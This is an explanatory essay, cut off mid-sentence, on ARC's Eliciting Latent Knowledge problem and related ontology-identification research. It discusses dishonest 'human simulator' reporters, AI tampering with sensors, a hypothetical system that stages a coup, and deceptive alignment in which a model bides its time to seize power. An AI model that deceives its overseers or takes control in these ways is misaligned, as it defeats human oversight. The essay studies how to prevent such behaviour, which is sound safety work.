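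If the labels are all correct, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the data equally well, but a labeling mistake can favor the human simulator. Suppose that in one of a million examples, a robber has left a good fake on the pedestal, and the person writing the labels is fooled and writes "yes". The direct translator answers "no", which counts as an error in training, so its loss is one in a million. The human simulator predicts that a person would be fooled and answers "yes", so its loss is zero. In a way, the human simulator was always the more accurate model of the labels, because they came from a person looking at videos.

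This applies to mistakes that follow from how people see and think. The human simulator can't predict when someone will hit the wrong key, so it gains nothing from that kind of error. Even a predictable mistake need not decide the outcome if it affects only one label in a million and something else about the training strongly favours honesty. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider labelling errors the less serious problem. They see several promising ways to reduce them, whereas even with perfect labels the human simulator would fit the data as well as the direct translator. They also expect that any method that reliably produced the direct translator from perfect labels would still work if a few labels were wrong.

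### The problem stated in general

The vault illustrates a general problem, which starts from what Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark. This is an ordinary model, M, with loss L(M), that developers have trained without any safety measures. In the vault example, M is the predictor and L(M) measures how badly it predicts video, but M could also label images or earn rewards in a game.

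To solve ELK for a model M, someone must supply a modified model, M⁺, and a way to train it that uses a similar amount of computation. M⁺ takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs as M, and can then answer a question Q in natural language. M⁺ must meet three conditions.

1. It runs in about the same time as M.
2. When nobody asks a question, L(M⁺) is about the same as L(M).
3. When someone asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer, A′.

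The first two conditions rule out some easy solutions. For example, a predictor restricted to concepts that people already use might give answers that are easy to trust, but it would predict badly and fail the second condition. The third condition allows for errors that come from the predictor's ignorance. If the predictor has no knowledge that a thief is coming, M⁺ may wrongly say that the diamond will be safe.

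Almost all the difficulty is in the word "knows", which the authors do not formally define. They instead list informal signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something. Suppose that, in the flawless tampering example, M⁺ answers "yes" to the question "Is the camera showing the room?"

Whether the camera works is a definite question about the world, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers. People roughly understand what a working camera does, so they know how its state affects what they see. The model can predict how people talk about cameras, including imaginary cases, and it answers correctly when people can tell what has happened. A good forecast of the video depends on whether the camera works, and some part of the model's calculation reliably tracks this, which improves its predictions. In this case, the model forecast a peaceful room during a robbery. The forecast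 was right because of that part of the calculation, and it would have been badly wrong if the camera had been working.

A model could perhaps show all these signs without knowing something, or know it without showing them all. The authors have no test for these signs that would work on an arbitrary model, so people have to judge each case, which would be a serious weakness if the argument depended on doubtful ones. So far it hasn't had to, because the known strategies fail in cases like this one, where hardly anyone would dispute that the model had the information. The authors don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem.

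### Narrow elicitation

ARC also limits the questions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, whose right answer is unambiguous and known by the model. ARC calls this narrow elicitation. The model doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle what a word means in a doubtful case.

They illustrate the limits with a chair. An AI system describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, while its users think of solid objects that stay the same. At 7:06 someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. Nothing in the system's own description stays the same for a minute, but it should still answer "yes". The person's idea of a chair that stays the same is a sound explanation of why the chair looks just as it did at 7:05.

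Now suppose that at 7:05 someone replaced the chair with an identical one. It would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. It looks the same because someone picked a matching replacement. If the person had instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, philosophers could argue about whether it was still the same chair. Narrow elicitation doesn't require an answer to that question, but it would still be wrong to say that nothing had happened to the chair.

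The same test separates a video of people who are safe from a video of actors, lifelike machines or a moving picture held in front of the camera. In each of these deceptions, somebody has deliberately made the scene look normal. The owners need to know that the normal explanation is false, but they don't need the details of the true one.

The problem does not require an AI to reveal every disturbing fact. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number, tiny machines in his brain affect his choice, and he says 7. People explain such a choice as chance, so "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts "chance" as an answer. If the machines had instead replaced the part of his brain that remembers the capital of France, and he said "Paris", it would be false to say that he answered from what he learned at school.

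Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely. People could use them to make sure they were alive, well and free to think, and leave the harder questions to their future selves. The authors sketch how this might guide an AI system. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, asks what happened to each, and chooses the one whose judgement they would most trust. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for many steps. The system then picks the action it predicts the last version would approve of. It would not need to predict these future selves' opinions in detail, because for a long time its main job would be to keep people safe and preserve their options.

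They themselves raise an objection to the idea that narrow elicitation would be enough. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person who saw it decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any step, so narrow questions would not reveal the manipulation. They suggest considering all the other advertisements the person might just as happily have watched. In almost all of those cases the person would not care about paperclips, so the odd conclusion should count for little. They say that making this precise would be very complicated, and it may depend on asking a model what would have happened otherwise, which could go beyond ELK. The case that narrow elicitation is hard is therefore much more developed than the case that it would be enough. They would start with narrow elicitation either way, since a method that fails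 on plain questions is unlikely to do better on subtle ones.

### Models that learn or optimize

The predictor in these examples does all its learning during training, but a more capable one might keep learning while it runs. For example, it might work out what objects are in the room, then train a small model to simulate quickly how they interact. That inner model would also have latent knowledge, and a translation learned in advance would not cover it, because the inner model could be different for every input.

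The reporter would need to train an inner reporter each time. If it trained the inner reporter only to give the answers people would give, the result could be another human simulator, for the same reason that the developers' own first strategy might produce one. A predictor might also use an inner model to plan its calculations, much as a person decides what to work out on paper, and those calculations could produce further knowledge.

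Christiano and colleagues had some preliminary ideas about such cases. One was to have the reporter point out the inner learner to the people doing the training, who could then apply a solution to ELK to it directly. But this requires a solution for the simpler case, in which the predictor just does inference in an unfamiliar net and the task is to find how that net corresponds to the human one. They called this task ontology identification, and they concentrated on it because they expected any answer for models that learn or optimize to build on it. They were very uncertain whether it made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%.

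## How does ARC judge a proposed solution, and is its standard reasonable?

Without a formal definition of knowledge, nobody can prove that a training strategy solves ELK, so Christiano and colleagues test strategies with a two-player game. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker looks for a possible world in which that training produces a reporter that gives plainly false answers even though the predictor has the correct information.

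### The builder and the breaker

A round has five moves. The vault owners' first strategy, which trains the reporter only on questions people can answer, loses like this.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train on the easy questions and hope that honesty carries over to the hard ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case: the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but their nets have different variables.
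3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in this case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears or by showing that training would favour the good reporter after all.

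Here the builder has no reply at move five, because the two reporters answer every training question identically. The builder must start again with a new strategy. If the builder had found a flaw in the story, the breaker would have needed a new test case.

The fifth move can succeed. Christiano's story about a guide that describes the world atom by atom failed this way until he replaced the atoms with simpler concepts.

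The rules put the burden of proof on the builder. The breaker only has to show that training could produce the bad reporter, so a strategy loses even if nobody knows which reporter training would produce.

Most rounds are informal. An idea such as "label only the examples people are sure about" could become many different algorithms, and the breaker first tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is hard, the builder fills in some details, which leaves the breaker fewer algorithms to defeat. Christiano and colleagues compare this informality to a mathematician leaving out routine steps of a proof that they could supply. If they try to make a counterexample precise and fail, they take it as a sign that they have relied too much on intuition.

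ARC hopes the game will end in one of two ways. The builder may find a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. Or the breaker may find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes ARC doubt whether ELK is possible.

### What the breaker must show

To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. For example, the vault's AI system might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the reporter might say the diamond is still in the room.

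If the model can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms, it can interpret the question. The answer that the diamond is still in the room is clearly wrong, because the real diamond is no longer in the building. The model also has this information, since its prediction that the camera will show a diamond depends on the fake.

The second requirement excludes many puzzles. In one example, an AI system knows that viruses cause flu, while its users blame miasma, a kind of bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the answer to be "yes", since the users' word roughly refers to whatever makes guests at the same party fall ill together. They would like it to be "no" if a poisoner had targeted the people on the guest list. But they would never accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, because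 the users' idea of it is too vague.

ARC treats a strawberry that an AI system makes from scratch in a similar way. The system doesn't have to decide whether the object is really a strawberry, which depends on what arrangements of atoms count as one, but people should still be able to find out that nobody picked it from a plant.

These limits make the breaker's job harder and keep disputes about what knowledge is out of the argument. If the breaker runs out of clear cases and can only say "maybe that's a mistake", ARC will count it as considerable progress. A strategy that reached this point could still mislead people about subtler things, and the players would have to judge for themselves whether it had.

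### Why a simple test case is enough

Real predictors are messier than a Bayes net, but a single possible exception refutes a strategy meant to work for any predictor. The breaker also doesn't have to describe details of the world that have no plausible bearing on whether a reporter is honest, such as the name of the president in 2024. In the vault example, the breaker has to specify only how the predictor makes its predictions and how the people who write the labels reach their answers. This story must be logically consistent and physically possible.

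Success in a simple case proves much less than failure does. A strategy that worked for Bayes nets might fail on a real network that relies on rough shortcuts, uses different models for different situations, or makes long deductions. Christiano and colleagues would move on to messier systems after solving the simple cases, and they expect to need experiments at some point.

ARC would find it strange if a strategy failed on a Bayes net but worked on every network anyone will ever build. In a Bayes net, ARC can describe what an honest reporter would do, and it sees no reason why training should be forced to produce a dishonest one in that case alone. ARC also tried several other simple test cases, and similar counterexamples defeated the same strategies. This makes it unlikely that the Bayes net is a misleading test case, though it doesn't rule it out.

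### Why plan for the worst case?

The same rules allow the breaker to imagine AI systems far more capable than any that exist, or that may ever exist. Christiano and colleagues defend this mainly by arguing that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work well for years, then fail soon after the systems overtake people in a few important areas. Researchers might get little warning, because weaker systems are not capable enough to show the problem. If AI were also improving quickly, researchers would have very little time to find another method.

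They also repeat Christiano's argument that a high standard speeds up the work, and add that a demanding goal narrows the search for a solution.

Many machine learning researchers had told Christiano and colleagues that alignment theory lacks feedback and has only a loose connection to real risks. They share much of this concern and think theorists need a substitute for experiments or proofs, so they use the game. A strategy either handles a concrete case or fails, and they say each counterexample is backed by a story in which a capable AI system deliberately and permanently takes control from people. The game gives real feedback about whether a strategy has a flaw, but it doesn't measure how often a trained model would fail because of it.

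The standard therefore has the drawback of treating all imperfect strategies alike. Suppose one strategy produces an honest reporter for 95% of the predictors that training might create, and another does so for 5%. Both lose the game as soon as the breaker describes a single failure. But a company that had to release a system next year would care a great deal about the difference, and would do better to rank strategies by how much they lower the chance of disaster.

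Christiano and colleagues do not rank strategies this way, but they argue that the work would be useful even if no strategy passed. Engineers who know where the best strategy breaks down know what to measure and watch for. Strategies that failed on paper would still be available if simpler ones began to fail in practice, and the group's best guess at a practical method would use many of them. Anyone who hopes to hand alignment research over to AI systems could also check the systems' work better if people had already done some of the research.

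ARC thinks people who expect alignment to turn out well usually rely on one of two hopes. Some expect ELK to be easy, either because the first strategy will work or because researchers will learn to read what a network is doing. Others expect weaker AI systems to be enough. People would train these systems with debate or similar methods on tasks that people can follow, and the systems could then help solve alignment.

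Neither group would be content to leave ELK unsolved if it proved to be a real problem. The authors had met nobody who would happily let AI systems build a factory in Tanzania without knowing whether it made tiny drones designed to kill everyone. The game considers only possible failures, so it can't refute either hope. ARC plans to have something ready in case both hopes are wrong.

### Is ELK the heart of alignment?

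By early 2022, alignment researchers in Berkeley were often discussing ELK, and some newcomers spent weekend retreats on it. Many were unsure how it fitted into a larger plan and asked whether solving it would solve alignment. Christiano and colleagues think it would not, but they see ELK as a narrow problem that may contain most of the difficulty of a much wider one.

They explain this with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train a highly intelligent AI system is to have it bake cakes. The system, Cakey, is scored from 1 to 10 on how delicious each cake is. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. The developers want Cakey's knowledge and skill without its goal, and their plan for getting them has four steps.

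1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's. This combines imitative generalization with amplification.
2. The best instructions may be useful but opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". Solve ELK, so that people can translate the model of the world behind them into things they care about, such as whether people are alive.
3. Write down a procedure that the person can follow to score predicted futures, using both the model and the translation.
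4. Train a reward model to reproduce these scores, and use it to train a new system, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

ARC looked for cases in which each step would fail and concluded that much of the difficulty lies in the second. If the second step fails, the person in the third has an excellent forecast of the future but can't tell whether anyone in it is alive.

The other steps, however, are far from certain. The first depends on imitative generalization, which ARC considers even more speculative than amplification and debate. If imitative generalization can't be made to work, ELK could still help catch a system that tampers with its cameras, but this argument for treating ELK as central to alignment would fail.

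In the third step, Christiano and colleagues use their chain of future selves, in which each person judges only the next day or so. This avoids asking how good a future would be. The answer might depend on whether some alien form of life matters morally, and people may not yet have the concepts to decide that.

For instance, someone might compare who they would be tomorrow if the AI system locked the door tonight with who they would be if it didn't. If they would be fed with the door locked but miss a meal with it unlocked, they would probably rather trust the fed version of themselves with the next decision. To compare the two, they only need to ask simple factual questions, such as whether the door was locked and whether they ate. Harder cases should seldom arise in a future worth choosing, because something has already gone wrong if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy.

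This works only if several assumptions hold. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI system gathers resources and influence on their behalf. People must be willing to have AI systems do the basics and wait while they work out what they want. They must also choose sensibly, since small mistakes at each handover could add up. ARC replies that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow.

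ARC is less sure whether it is reasonable to also require the system to say what a person would answer next week if the system took one action now and another later. ARC thinks it may be, because any system that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities anyway.

Even if all four steps went perfectly, the new Cakey might behave well in training only because it was waiting for a chance to seize power. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. They often separate the problem of finding a reward worth maximizing (outer alignment) from the problem of producing a system that really pursues it (inner alignment). The four-step plan addresses outer alignment. Christiano and colleagues expect the techniques to help with inner alignment too, because in both ELK and deceptive alignment, training has to produce an honest model rather than a dishonest one with the same loss.

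ARC's researchers set aside many topics that other theorists study, including what makes something an agent, how to deal with inconsistent human values, and which theory of decision-making is right. They expect some of these to come up again, but think people will make more progress on them once solving a concrete problem requires an answer.

### Could a reporter keep up?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argued that ELK leaves out the part of alignment that matters most. He expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", rapidly becoming capable in many new areas while the things that kept them aligned stop working. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who invented birth control.

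Soares considers a plan in which developers train a reporter alongside an AI system. A third system uses what the reporter reveals to bring out bad behaviour, so that gradient descent can correct it. The first of his two objections is that a system's new abilities may not come from gradient descent, in the way that much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Adjusting the parameters might then fail to correct the bad behaviour, or correct it too slowly.

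His second objection is that the reporter may no longer be able to read the system's concepts. Someone who studied mammal brains throughout their evolution might learn to decode what the animals see, but then fail when one species invents language and starts to think about topology. A reporter that does keep pace with the AI system must itself be highly capable, and the developers then have to keep it honest through the same sudden change. Soares describes the plan as "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

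Soares attributes the plan to an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, because Christiano was on holiday when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He also warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals he discusses. The third system is not part of the problem as ARC states it, but both objections would apply to any reporter.

Christiano and colleagues partly anticipated the first when they considered predictors that learn while they run. They also mentioned predictors that contain competing processes or pick up ways of thinking from their surroundings, which is close to Soares's point about culture. They were wary of studying either ontology identification or learned optimization by assuming the other is solved, because both lines of research could miss the real difficulty.

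Christiano later gave Soares a fuller answer. He thought that if the AI system runs its own search for better ideas, aligning that search is much like aligning gradient descent, though it is complicated by the search happening inside the model. If the system invents new ways of thinking, he thought that a system aligned up to that point would try to keep them aligned, and that people should help it as they would help future researchers. He considered these real problems but saw no reason to think they were fatal.

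On the second objection, he denied that the reporter has to decode a fully trained alien mind. Training would update the reporter along with the model, so the task after each small step of gradient descent is to find a good reporter, starting from one that was good just before the step. He asked for a concrete description of something an AI system might compute that would make this impossible. His answer is persuasive when gradient descent changes the model gradually, but much less so if the system gains most of its new abilities between training steps. Soares's first objection is therefore the more serious of the two.

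Soares and Christiano also disagree about method. If researchers study only failures they can describe concretely, they may miss one that nobody yet knows how to describe. Christiano compares this worry to telling a cryptographer, who is trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting messages, that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The warning may be true, but it gives the cryptographer nothing to fix, and a deeper pattern ought to show up in particular cases. This is a good argument for working on known failures first, but a much weaker one for trusting a system because it has passed every test people could think of.

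Soares also thinks truth is a harder goal than it looks. A diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a certain lattice, but whether an answer is truthful depends on the listener's state of mind, on what an honest speaker may leave out, and on which translations of unfamiliar concepts count as manipulation. ARC's narrow questions avoid much of this difficulty because the reporter may leave out whatever its users have no concepts for. But they don't address his more basic objection that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds.

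### Will AI systems think in unfamiliar concepts?

The breaker's best stories depend on an AI system that uses different concepts from people to understand the world. Such a mismatch only has to be possible to defeat a strategy, but how urgent it is to solve ELK depends on how likely the mismatch is.

Christiano and colleagues most often use the example of a system that represents the world as atoms while people think about solid objects, though they don't consider this case very likely. They also imagine a system that makes predictions about society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a messier mismatch, in which the system's internal workings are neither more detailed nor more general than human concepts and may not look like concepts at all. They point to the large language models of the time, in which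 researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. They accept that these models might mostly be using human concepts that nobody had yet found, but think models could also become harder to understand as they overtake people.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful. In Soares's account, again given through an imaginary Wentworth, useful concepts share a form that depends on the world and not on who is thinking about it. People who understood that form might be able to recognise the concepts of a very unfamiliar AI system. This would make finding the direct translator easier, but not automatic. Soares doubts that Wentworth is right, but he praises the idea for addressing the real problem, because it is meant to identify a system's concepts in a way that still works when the system changes how it divides up the world. ARC's work on ontology identification has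 much the same aim.

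## Can better training data produce an honest model?

If AI systems do think in unfamiliar concepts, their developers need a way to favour the direct translator over the human simulator, and the obvious place to start is improving the labels. The vault owners' first strategy failed because a reporter could match every label by predicting what a person would conclude. Suppose the training data included a robbery that nobody could detect on video, but that the developers knew about from another source. The human simulator would answer that the diamond was safe, and this wrong answer would increase its loss.

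Christiano and colleagues describe three ways to get labels like this. Each catches the dishonest reporter that the previous one missed, but a more capable dishonest reporter then takes its place.

### Ask someone to fool the observers

The developers ask a trusted operator to control the vault's actuators and fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened, so they then write the labels.

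Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who sees the video and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. The observer is as clever as the operator, but checking three of the 100 at random gives only a 3% chance of including the right one. The gap can be far wider if the operator encrypts a message, because an equally clever observer might need an astronomically long time to decipher it.

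Training on the operator's example defeats the human simulator, which copies the observer's answer and gets the example wrong. The direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the hack. Sometimes the predictor will miss the hack too, and then even an honest answer will count as an error.

The breaker replies that the operator and the observer still share the same concepts, so the observer would follow the trick if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore simulate a far more thorough observer, one who goes through all 100 vulnerabilities and finds number 9. Perfect reasoning would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker requires only that the reporter make the best inference it can with human concepts. It will still miss some tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor will have missed those too. A predictor that correctly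 forecasts a peaceful video after the hack must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter doing its best can identify it too. The training data then contain no example on which the direct translator does better than this reporter.

The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI system uses knowledge that no person has. For example, the system might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory, under conditions that would look harmless to anyone who didn't know the physics. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the thorough human simulator would report that nothing was wrong.

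One might object that the operator in the training data always knew what they had done, so a reporter that predicts the operator's answers should predict that the operator knows about this attack too. Christiano and colleagues reply that a human who carried it out would probably have stumbled on it by accident and would be as surprised as the observer. They concede that this isn't the most likely explanation for such a strange sequence of actions. But nothing in the training data was so improbable, and the reporter could easily generalise this way. The most likely explanation might be no better, since it could be that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI system has taken over.

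### Teach people more

If people don't know enough physics, they could learn more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything that improves human understanding, such as reading a book, considering a thought experiment or running a laboratory. Ordinary science would be too slow to keep up with a fast-learning AI system, so AI assistants would do much of the work and explain what they found. Developers would train the assistants with debate, amplification or a similar method.

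The operator could then use the new knowledge to plan tampering that nobody could have thought of before. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would get these examples wrong, however well it reasoned.

The assistants might be dangerous, or the methods for training them might not work. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume the best case, in which the training works and the assistants are safe and honestly explain whatever they can. Their counterexample concerns the resources this approach would require.

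Gradient descent keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it, while science, as "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the term, adds only what people understand. There is no obvious reason why the two should take the same effort to reach the same knowledge, and for some kinds of knowledge gradient descent may take much less. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape into which a protein folds. One could train a more powerful successor that only predicts shapes, or one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could plausibly take far more effort to train. The best way to do biology might then be to train large networks that people don't understand at all, beyond knowing that their predictions are good.

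ARC requires a solution to use only slightly more computation than the ordinary system, the unaligned benchmark. Without that limit, the developers could keep funding science until people understood everything the predictor did. But a competitor who didn't wait would have an equally capable system at a fraction of the cost, which would put pressure on the developers to skip the explanations too. Ideally, ARC wants the extra cost to grow more slowly than the cost of the system itself. If the cost of training a system rose 100-fold while the cost of making it honest rose only tenfold, an extra cost of 10% of the training cost would fall to 1%.

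People can learn some of the concepts the predictor uses within such a budget, but perhaps not all of them. The new dishonest reporter makes the best inference it can from the best concepts people could have learned for that money. As far as the developers and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it fails to report an attack that depends on anything beyond those concepts.

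The protein example offers only intuitive support for this, since nobody has trained the two models it compares. Christiano and colleagues allow that the builder could win by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources, but they don't see how the builder would show this. The strategy therefore loses under ARC's rules, although nobody knows how often understanding would require so many more resources than prediction.

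### Let people adopt the best model

The third strategy is for people to use gradient descent themselves, since they can't compete with it. It relies on imitative generalization, which here means searching for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. A network learns to estimate what people with AI assistants would predict after adopting any given change, so the search doesn't have to consult them every time. This should produce the best model of the world possible within the budget, including parts that science would have taken far too long to find. The operator adopts this model and uses it to run the vault and label the videos. A reporter that knows only what science could have taught people now gets some of the labels wrong.

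ARC considers this more speculative than the other strategies, but again assumes that the technical problems can be solved. The hope is that the new model will add an account of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case it has neither concept, as in Christiano's earlier story about a guide to the world written without any human concepts. The operator can then predict the video very well but does not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room. The familiar words might also remain but change meaning. If a variable was still called "diamond" but now tracked whether the camera showed one, an operator who didn't notice would confidently write false labels.

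Developers could try to avoid this by using gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as transistors, and fitting the results into a picture of the world that people already understand. Christiano and colleagues do not rely on this approach because they are planning for a world in which broad, incomprehensible models are extremely useful and someone will want to use them.

ARC's researchers don't think the builder is stuck, because understanding a model may be much easier than discovering it. Suppose our universe were a simulation, and the aliens who ran it gave us its code, a computer powerful enough to run it, and a program that turns the simulation into a video of us walking around and talking. Working out the code unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years. If we could watch it run, we might need only a few years to find out which parts of it were trees or diamonds,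 and the right match might be obvious once we found it.

If people could recognise the right match, they could use this ability to define a loss and train a reporter on it. But Christiano and colleagues want to be able to describe how people would recognise it, for any model the breaker might propose. There may be no time to carry out the full procedure, but they want to be convinced that a team with enough time could. They have no such procedure, and without one, the developers still have a model that predicts very well, but their search for a reporter may produce another human simulator.

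Better data can still help. Christiano and colleagues say that if they were given a powerful AI system with almost no time to prepare, they would use all the labels they could get. They would collect labels from people likely to make different mistakes, have a small number checked with extreme care, and push debate and amplification as far as possible. They would also hide some of the data from the predictor, so that it would be less certain what its human evaluators could detect. They think deliberately tricky examples and better-informed labellers together have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

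### What remains

An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or a model uses to describe the world. The third strategy fails because of an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's categories differ from ours. The remaining problem is ontology identification, or finding how the predictor's model of the world corresponds to the human one.

The three kinds of mismatch that Christiano and colleagues describe may not be equally hard. If the AI system tracks atoms where people see solid objects, the translation between the two may be fairly easy to find. Scientists are good at working out how small things make up large ones, and a suitable penalty during training might pick out the translation.

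The danger is different when a system forecasts politics from general principles about how ideas spread, without representing any particular voter's beliefs. The system could still predict what a voter would say, and a reporter might answer from those predicted words.

In the messier mismatch that worries ARC most, the system's ways of reasoning might be mixed up with its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations with no levels at all. Christiano and colleagues admit that they don't have the language to describe such systems. This leaves a gap in their case, because their one fully worked example, the Game of Life, has a predictor that tracks every cell and so resembles the mismatch over atoms, which they consider unlikely.

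Researchers who study networks' internal workings face the same difficulty. If a single neuron tracks whether there is a diamond in the room, they can read it after checking that it doesn't track whether a person would *think* there is a diamond. But if "diamond" corresponds to some complicated function of the whole network, many functions may look right, and researchers can invent the structure they hoped to find. They need a rule for choosing between interpretations. Christiano and colleagues point out that developers could use such a rule to train a reporter, so it would be a plausible solution to ELK.

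### Earlier versions of the problem

Researchers at MIRI were interested in ontology identification long before Christiano and his co-authors were. Christiano and his co-authors say that anyone who finds ELK important should give those researchers significant credit, and they considered calling their own problem "narrow ontology identification".

The earliest account they know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. It describes an agent that understands classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature. The goal is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it can't make plans until it has translated the goal. Its designers could avoid this crisis by defining the goal in terms of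 what the agent senses, because the senses stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this solution because people care about the room itself and the agent might manipulate its own sensors.

His proposal was to look for a map, φ, that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state s, averaged over those probabilities. To find φ, he also looked for a map back, φ⁻¹, and asked that each model be able to stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back, and end up close to the new model's own prediction:

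φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁.

T₀ and T₁ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states in the old and new models, with one pair for each action. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will sense.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the middle square of the new corridor almost evenly between the two inner squares of the old one. The translated goal gave the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would want.

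He described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. Christiano and colleagues add an objection that applies even to small ones. If a thief has replaced the camera feed, the sensors will show exactly what they would in an untouched vault. The best-fitting map therefore pairs the robbed vault with "the diamond is safe", which is the human simulator's mistake. In the corridor, nobody had tampered with the agent's senses. Taylor and colleagues later proposed learning a measure of how similar two possible worlds are, assuming that worlds change slowly and that similar worlds respond in similar ways. ARC liked the intuition but couldn't turn it into an approach to ELK.

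ARC's version of the problem differs from MIRI's mainly in being easier. MIRI wanted a translation good enough to judge actions that would make the world very unfamiliar, so its discussions often concerned borderline cases. ARC wants only plain answers to straightforward questions. ARC also considers a person questioning a network trained by gradient descent, whereas De Blanc considered an agent that revises its own model, and ARC is less sure that the network will contain anything like a tidy model of the world. Christiano and colleagues think the focus on trained networks is mostly a matter of framing.

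Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, came closer to ARC's central counterexample. His *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016) considers teaching an AI system what a strawberry is by showing it examples. The system receives only pixels from a webcam, while the teacher wants it to learn about the object that caused them. The related page *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the whole chain of causes, in which a strawberry comes from a farm, one user puts it on a pedestal, and another sees it, classifies it and presses a button. The teacher is referring to the strawberry, even though the label comes from the button. A system that learns "things that look like gloves on the webcam" could succeed by putting a monitor showing a glove in front of the lens. *Task identification problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, mentions a system that takes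 "glove" to mean anything that presses the glove-labelling button.

Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially their own problem, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about where to start. He stressed that the best predictor of the labels will always take account of the person who presses the button, including that person's errors. ARC considers such errors the easier problem, and suggests training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. The critic may often leave people unsure, which is acceptable as long as they remain confident about enough examples. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can also tolerate more errors than one that needs a billion. If a handful of labels would make training produce the human simulator instead of the honest reporter, developers may be able to identify those labels by their unusual influence, then recheck or discard them.

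John Wentworth approached the problem through human values. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People rank a world low if they see mass graves on the news, but not if a massacre goes unreported, so the system may learn that they want killings kept out of the news. People care about many things they will never observe, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago is now happy. These are latent variables in people's models of the world. Wentworth asks which features of the real world, or of another model, these variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

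Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to a human concept. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. The concept "tree" is more promising, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Christiano and colleagues consider Wentworth's problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification, though they can exclude cases like ghosts because they limit themselves to clear questions.

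Abram Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the name, doubted that people should want to match up two models. If an AI system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, and its user doesn't trust that belief, even a perfect translation of the user's goals will lead to plans that the user has reason to distrust. The objection is stronger against a system that acts on its translation than against ARC's reporter, which only answers questions. But it also applies to the reporter, because an honest reporter will repeat the predictor's mistakes.

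## Can a penalty during training select the honest model?

Even when no data that people can label will separate the direct translator from the human simulator, the two work differently inside. The direct translator reads the predictor's conclusions, while the human simulator reasons from the predicted video. A penalty, or regularizer, on some feature of how the human simulator works might steer training away from it, even though its answers look perfect. Christiano and colleagues tried five regularizers and found a counterexample to each, but they were much less sure of some counterexamples than of others.

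### The combined objective

Each training example consists of a video, the vault's actions and a question that a person thinks has a clear answer. The person's judgement of the reporter's answer gives a loss, which is 0 for a good answer. Training then minimizes

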